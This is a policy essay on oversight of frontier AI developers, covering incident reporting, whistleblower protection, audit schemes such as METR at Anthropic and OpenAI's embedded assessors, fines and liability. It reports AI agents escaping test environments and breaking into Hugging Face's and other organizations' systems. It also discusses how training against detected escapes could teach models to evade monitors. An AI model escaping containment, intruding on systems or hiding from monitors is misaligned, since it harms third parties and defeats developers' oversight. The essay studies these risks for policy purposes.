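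Organizations can under-report incidents even when they act in good faith. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, mostly because staff had not recognized the events as reportable. Vague terms such as "deceptive techniques" could similarly keep staff at an AI company from recognizing reportable incidents.

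AI developers have already missed incidents recorded in their own files. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs from its cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems. According to Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it. One company's disclosure can therefore help another find incidents it missed. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is weak because it never begins for a developer that doesn't search its logs.

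A similar problem can arise in training. A developer under pressure to report fewer escapes may train its models against the escapes it detects. That could teach them to stay contained, or to escape only in ways the monitors miss. Reports would fall in either case.

Several designs reduce these incentives. The most direct is to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would. A company that found no incidents because it did not look would then be breaking the law. Arnold and Llerena add that risk assessments need minimum requirements, or a company can avoid a reporting duty by assessing less. A law can also start the reporting period at reasonable suspicion, as the EU Code does when a signatory suspects that its model was involved.

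Other measures make reporting less damaging to companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that they aren't penalized for finding problems early. Leniency for prompt reports, as in aviation, would go further, but it would be hard to defend for an incident that injured people outside the company. A regulator could also publish how many test runs each company had monitored alongside its number of incidents, which would show that the company in the example was careful.

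The most reliable check is a source the developer does not control. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a reporting portal open to the public as well as to developers, so a victim can use it. But while the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, reviewing the public's is optional. Requiring it to read victims' reports would be an inexpensive improvement.

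### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can see warning signs before an incident, such as the messages that one OpenAI team noticed in May, while victims see only its last stage. Whistleblower protection laws bar employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger, and usually also override contracts that would keep workers silent.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, putting nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law offered him little help. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws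 protect people who report illegal acts, but most of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

SB 53 partly fills that gap by protecting employees who report activities they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

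The protection also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Someone in Kokotajlo's position who wanted to warn the public would still be taking a risk. A security engineer who wanted to tell the state about the escaped agents in June might also have been taking a risk, because it would have been hard to show a danger on the scale of 50 deaths.

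EU law protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Whistleblowers can report to an authority and, in some circumstances, go public, for example if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. The directive covers only suspected breaches of the law, but ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

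Proving retaliation is difficult under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

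Congress has considered broader protection but has not enacted it. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. It would also stop companies from making staff waive these rights. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included whistleblower protections in their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The version they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act dropped those protections but kept a reporting channel that members of the public could use. Under the July version, an employee could have warned the under secretary of commerce about an escaped model, but the bill would not have stopped the company from firing the employee for doing so.

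## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

Employees who see a danger may understand it well, but they risk losing their jobs if they report it. Outside auditors don't face that risk, but they see only what the company shows them and may depend on it for fees or for permission to return. A good audit scheme gives outside auditors the access that employees have while keeping them independent of the company.

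### Compliance, danger and adequacy

People use "audit" for quite different kinds of assessment. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. A model evaluation checks whether a particular model is dangerous. An assurance opinion is a judgement on whether the company's practices are good enough.

A company can truthfully announce that it passed a compliance audit even when other reviewers correctly find flaws in its safety testing. Suppose a company commits in its framework to run a hacking test ten times on each new model and to add safeguards if the model succeeds more than three times. A new model succeeds twice, so the company releases it. A compliance auditor finds ten attempts in the logs and reports no breach. A model evaluator with better tools gets the same model to succeed eight times out of ten. An assessor writing an assurance opinion objects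 that the test was too easy and that the staff who ran it reported to the head of sales.

Model evaluation is the most established of these. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and this kind of review is closer to an assurance opinion than to a model evaluation.

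| Scheme | Main question | Who answers it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text: large developers | Compliance | Third-party auditor | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: very large developers | Adequacy | Licensed verification organization | At least every six months, once the government has licensed one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly compliance | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 |
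| White House Accord | Left open | Outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably adequacy, against government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Not law |
| METR at Anthropic | Adequacy and danger | Nonprofit evaluator | Since August 2026 |
| OpenAI's pilots | Mostly danger, with some review of OpenAI's own tests | Three research groups and an interpretability company | Since November 2026 |

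### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the bill, which Trahan's office published, would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, although the developer could insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

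Very large developers, the bill's top tier, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. This is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate, including those for internal use. The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules on this access only if they were narrowly tailored to protect confidential information. The verifier would have to describe in its report any serious limit on its access.

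A report would start a short exchange:

- **Day 0:** The verifier sends its report to the developer and the under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
- **Day 14:** The developer states how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
- **Day 21:** The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- **Day 30:** The developer sends this opinion to the under secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

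The bill itself would require the developer to respond to the recommendations but not to follow them. The under secretary would decide in later rules when corrective action is compulsory. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

The bill provides a faster route for the gravest cases. A verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that it is inadequately controlled in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start only at that determination, a cautious verifier could spend weeks making sure first, although the bill also requires the referral "as soon as practicable". Developers below the top tier would have no verifier to make a referral.

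### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

Under the bill, verifiers judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that this means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the harms.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits a year, and a catastrophe it might cause would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 0.4%, since 0.4% of $5 trillion is $20 billion. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% expects $5 billion of harm a year and would pass the model, while one who puts it at 1% expects $50 billion and would fail it. No existing test can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk for an event that has never happened, so the result depends on which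 expert the verifier believes.

Even with better estimates, a model could be twice as dangerous and still pass if its benefits doubled, so the most popular models would be allowed the most risk. The benefits might also go mainly to the company's customers, while people who never used the model bore the risk.

A developer can pass the benchmark even if it omits a cheap safeguard. A $50 million safeguard that would halve an expected harm of $5 billion is plainly worthwhile, but the model passes without it because the $20 billion in benefits already exceeds the harm. The same flaw could affect referrals. Read literally, the 72-hour duty applies only to a model that fails the benchmark, so a verifier would not have to refer an imminent danger if it thought the benefits were larger.

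British workplace safety law has a more usable test. An employer must reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which normally means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An auditor could apply this test to one safeguard at a time without estimating a model's total benefit to the country, but would still need to know roughly how much each one reduces risk.

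In practice, verifiers would probably replace the benchmark with something easier to measure. To get a licence, each applicant would submit a plan setting out its proposed tests and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part adequate. The under secretary would therefore make many of the judgements about acceptable risk when granting the licence. If the under secretary approved stricter methods for one verifier than for another, developers could hire the more lenient one.

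Supporters see competition between methods as an advantage. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill provides some of that accountability and gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy.

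But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for years before anything exposed its mistakes. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work if one error could bankrupt them, but with liability mostly gone, the threat of losing its licence is almost the only pressure on a verifier to be careful.

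### Illinois, the Accord and the SAFE AI draft

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The state lets developers write their own frameworks, and auditors will have little else to measure a company against, so a weak framework will be easy to satisfy.

The White House Accord sets the earliest deadline but defines the task least clearly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with "auditors or evaluators", and a company could keep it by commissioning tests of a single model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents its new pilots as fulfilling its Accord commitments, and finds this plausible. One of those pilots starts in early December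 and lasts six weeks, so OpenAI can meet the deadline before the pilot ends.

Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, told the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". These evaluators wouldn't depend on the company's fees, and since a statute would give them access, the company couldn't dismiss them.

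A government salary doesn't guarantee independence, though. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report found that they deferred too readily to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. People who share a building with a company for years come to depend on its staff for information and goodwill. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves the inspectors it stations at power plants after at most seven years.

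### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

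METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits approving new evaluators' reports before publication. Anthropic's criteria call for financial independence and rule out evaluators that hold its shares. But Accenture has a commercial interest in the reputation of Anthropic's models, because since December 2025 it has run a business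 group that helps clients adopt them.

METR published its first large piece of work from inside Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

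Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR did publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

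METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A compliance audit that only checked whether Anthropic had applied its threshold might have missed this, because the dispute was about how to interpret the evidence.

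### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access in September. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

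| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model, activity logs and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings |
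| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

All four accept OpenAI's right to redact confidential information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, do not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limited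 its conclusions.

The restriction on what Transluce may publish about internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will study at least one such model but may publish results only on models that OpenAI has released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased research model, so the public would not learn what Transluce found about a model like that. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

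Goodfire's work is useful, but it is hardly an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. An assessor that may one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if its researchers never think about a sale.

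### The Gujarat experiment

The main dispute about all these schemes is over independence, and the best evidence on it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

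The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams repeated some of the measurements to check them.
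- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

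The experiment shows that inspectors from the same profession can report much more honestly on similar factories when the client can't choose or pay them. The plants received these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### Applying the Gujarat lessons to AI

Repeat checks would work for many model evaluations, because a second team can rerun a hacking test just as it can check a chimney reading against a new measurement. They would work less well for assurance opinions, since two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a company's monitoring is good enough. The choice of auditor matters more for these opinions, because nobody can easily prove that a lenient one was wrong.

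The July FRONTIER text already includes something like Gujarat's repeat checks. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. However, the developer would still choose its verifier. Congress could fund verifiers from a levy on developers and have the under secretary assign verifiers at random or in rotation, so that they would lose nothing by reporting problems.

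Developers would object to opening their systems to a firm they had not chosen, perhaps one that also worked for a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes their fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded evaluation teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A developer could have the right to reject an assigned verifier for a proven conflict of interest, as a party in court can challenge a juror. An unlimited right to reject would in effect let developers choose their own verifiers again.

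Selling other services to an audit client can also compromise an auditor's independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. The FRONTIER text leaves comparable rules for verifiers to the under secretary.

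METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That avoids the conflict the Gujarat auditors faced but leaves two others. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Banks, by contrast, can't expel their examiners. Gyges also points to personal ties. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees.

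METR's public disagreement in November is evidence against the claim that it approves whatever Anthropic does. It is weaker evidence of how METR would handle a finding that would stop a major product launch. In September, Anthropic refused an outside test by declining to submit its latest model to the UK's AISI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A legal right of access would protect METR's position better than any contract the company can end.

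### Levels of access and assurance

An auditor's access limits what it can conclude. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model requests and read the replies. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity. Even an auditor with perfect access to a model can't tell from it whether the company follows up on its own security alerts. Most questions about a company also require documents, training records and conversations with staff.

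In January 2026 a group led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing, proposed a common scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. The scale, set out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels add time, access and scrutiny of the whole organization. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The group proposed level 1 as a general baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

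Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would fall near the bottom of that scale. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to level 2, because it lasts longer and extends to the company's practices. Neither comes close to level 4. The evaluators use computers, logs and data that the company supplies, so a company determined to hide a training run probably could. This matters little if the main danger is honest error or wishful thinking, which outsiders with ordinary access can often catch, but it would matter a great deal if developers had agreed to slow down and each suspected the others of cheating.

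Public claims would also be easier to interpret if audit reports stated their level. A company can currently say it was "independently audited" whether the auditor ran a two-week test through a chat window or had unrestricted access for a year. A law could require reports to state the level.

### Too few auditors

The July FRONTIER text allows for a shortage of verifiers. Very large developers would have one year to hire a verifier after the government licenses one with spare capacity, so the requirement would never take effect if no suitable organization applied. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they are independent.

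METR spent 27.5 person-weeks, or two and a half people for eleven weeks, on one question at one company. At that rate, assessing four risks of similar difficulty twice a year at six developers would take roughly 1,320 person-weeks a year, or about 29 full-time specialists. That is a tiny workforce by the standards of accounting, but the specialists must understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has overlooked, and the companies they would inspect offer them far higher pay. A ban on serving two developers would also stop METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it does now.

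The bill would let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. For example, a large accounting firm could check records and internal controls and hire a small laboratory to test for biological risks. Subcontractors would face the same conflict-of-interest rules, so more assessments could use scarce experts without weakening independence. Subcontracting wouldn't create new experts, though, and an accounting firm with little technical knowledge might struggle to judge its subcontractor's work.

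## Supervision and penalties after a breach

In enforcement after the fact, an authority with legal powers acts once a company has broken a duty, either by ordering it to fix the breach or by punishing it. An auditor who finds that a developer skipped a promised test can publish the finding, but only such an authority can make the company run the test. The model may already have millions of users by then, whereas a licence would have required the company to get permission before release. Penalties protect the public mainly by deterring other companies from similar breaches.

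### Six tools and the evidence they need

Anderljung and colleagues left open which agency should enforce the rules, but they described most of the tools below and took many of their examples from financial regulation.

| Tool | What happens | Evidence the enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a certificate | A private certifier stops vouching for the company | Records the company agreed to show; repeat audits |
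| Public naming | The authority publishes its finding and the company's name | Documents strong enough to survive an appeal |
| Order to correct | The company must run the missing test or add the missing safeguard | Current knowledge of its systems, from document demands and inspections |
| Fine | The company pays for each violation or each day | Proof of what it did and for how long, from documents and staff testimony |
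| Exclusion from the market | The company may not sell, or a manager may not hold office | A record of serious or repeated breaches |
| Criminal liability | Courts fine or imprison those responsible | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what managers knew |

American and European financial supervisors already name people they have punished for insider trading. Since 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has also been able to bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve exclusion and harsher penalties for extreme cases, such as a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, ignores explicit instructions from the regulator and so causes billions of dollars in damage.

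An authority that can fine companies but can't demand evidence will mostly punish breaches that are visible from outside, such as a developer's failure to publish a safety framework, which anyone can check online. An investigator needs logs to prove that a developer ignored its framework's rules on internal use, and probably also a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify).

California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas under general state law. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and fine it for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Without such fines, a company with something serious to hide might be better off withholding the evidence.

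### The maximum fines

| Law or bill | Maximum | Who enforces it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Since August 2026 |
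| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Not law |

New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million in negotiations with the governor. California's SB 53 sets penalties only for large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

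The total penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a company promises a test and skips it for five models, California could plausibly claim $5 million, but the maximum is $1 million if the court treats the omission as one continuing decision.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned high-risk uses of AI, so its power to fine model developers began on schedule. However, developers have until August 2027 to make models they were selling before August 2025 comply with the Act.

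The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan included fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan says the July text's harshest penalties are for developers that disobey an emergency order. They could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties but did not give amounts.

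### Would a fine change the decision?

A company that thinks only about money will compare what it gains from a breach with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, or about $1.54 billion every four weeks, considers skipping four weeks of required testing. If the new model would raise sales by 10% over that period, and half of the extra sales are profit, skipping the tests is worth about $77 million. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 20%.

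| Penalty | Full amount | Expected cost at 20% | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $77 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $18 million | 86% |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $120 million | 13% |

On these hypothetical but not unreasonable figures, only the European fine would deter the company. California's fine would be a minor business expense. The daily fine would have to run for 385 days to have the same effect as the European fine, or about 96 days if the prosecutor could prove four violations at once.

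The table overstates the law's deterrent effect because it uses maximum fines. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, its expected fine would drop to $12 million. The gain may also be much larger than $77 million if early release lets a company take customers from a rival and keep them. If the gain were $200 million, even the full European fine would need a one-in-three chance of detection to deter a breach.

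In this arithmetic, doubling the chance of detection works as well as doubling the fine. It may work better in practice, since criminologists studying ordinary crime have mostly found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Whistleblowers, auditors and victims' reports make detection more likely, and so make every fine more effective. A legislature can also set the fine for each duty according to how easily a breach is detected. Missing documents are easy to notice, so a modest daily fine may be enough to get a framework published. A breach of the rules on internal use might have only a 2% chance of discovery, and the fine would then have to be almost $4 billion to outweigh the same gain.

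### Reputation and government contracts

Companies also fear for their reputation, but how much this adds to the threat of legal penalties depends on whom they have wronged. In 2008, Jonathan Karpoff and two other finance researchers found that when regulators caught American companies misreporting their finances, the companies lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputation as from all their legal penalties. In 2005, Karpoff and different co-authors had found no such effect for environmental violations, where a company's market value fell by about the amount of the legal penalty.

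This is probably because investors and customers abandon a company that has deceived them, but care less about one that has harmed strangers. Since catastrophic risks fall mostly on strangers, publicly naming a frontier developer should hurt it most when the breach also involves something its customers rely on, such as security or honest test results.

Governments are large customers too. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A 20% chance of losing the full $200 million is an expected loss of $40 million in sales, more than the $18 million for 90 days of fines. Federal agencies can also exclude a contractor from all new federal contracts, normally for up to three years. But few companies sell frontier models, and an agency that relies on one of these companies will be reluctant to exclude it.

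The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, even if the promise was voluntary. The White House Accord sets no penalties, but a company that signed it and then did nothing could still face such a case. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check those commitments against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

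### Investigations so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the best-known investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state's Office of Emergency Services had decided that the break-in was not a reportable incident, but that does not rule out a penalty, because SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta could therefore examine whether OpenAI had promised to contain and monitor its agents, and whether it did so. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on what OpenAI had promised.

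European cases tend to be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. An AI Act case of similar length that began this autumn would end in late 2028, when the model would be several generations old.

The US government's most drastic action against a developer's models in 2026 was a June order under export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the case as an example of the uncertainty that governments and developers face without a statute on how to manage such models. An export order can work within hours, but it is a clumsy way to make a company repair a safeguard because it addresses who may have access to a technology.

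Congress will probably investigate AI developers more from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Committees can't fine a company for breaking a safety rule, but they can publish their findings, which state attorneys general can use.

### Lawsuits by those harmed

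Civil liability works without a regulator, because the person harmed sues the developer for damages. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The Hugging Face break-in fits that rule almost exactly. OpenAI did not intend it, and Hugging Face was a third party that had not agreed to any test. In an ordinary negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If the draft's rule did not require proof of fault, Hugging Face would mainly have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the damage cost.

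The word "unintended" will be hard to apply in other cases. Suppose a customer tells an agent to get a supplier's price list "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the supplier's network. The developer did not intend the attack, but the customer arguably invited it. A court would have to decide whose intention counts, and whether the developer and the customer should share the cost.

The main liability proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove:

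- **AI LEAD Act:** The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary describes a federal bill that would apply product liability law to AI. Governments and private parties could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn.
- **CLAIM Act:** Trahan's draft from October 2026 concerns developers' liability when their agents cause harm. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
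- **Model state bill:** The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants developers to pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody can prove negligence or a defect. The Future of Life Institute would also ban forced arbitration and contracts that shift the cost to someone else, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.
- **RISE Act:** Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models.

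LawAI, a research institute, defended strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, during the debate over SB 1047. A company that must pay for harm regardless of fault has a reason to prevent it by whatever method works, whereas a company that is liable only if the state proves its safety plan was inadequate has a reason to prepare a plan that is hard to attack in court. LawAI considers the threat to innovation the strongest objection, and replies that a developer whose model does more good than harm should be able to pay for the harm. But such a developer may still be unable to pay, because much of the model's benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, while the damages would come out of its own revenue.

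A more basic problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million, so it would refuse to buy a $200 million safeguard that removed the whole risk. American nuclear law deals with a similar gap by making reactor owners buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion per accident. But insurers would struggle to price insurance against a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened.

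LawAI offers a partial answer by arguing that developers should also face consequences for smaller harms that show a catastrophe was reasonably likely. A court could then award more than the actual damage after an event like the Hugging Face break-in, while the company can still afford to pay. But the judge or jury would have to estimate how close the event came to something much worse, which is as hard for them as it is for an auditor.

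### The people who would do the enforcing

| Body | Main job | Capacity and limits |
|---|---|---|
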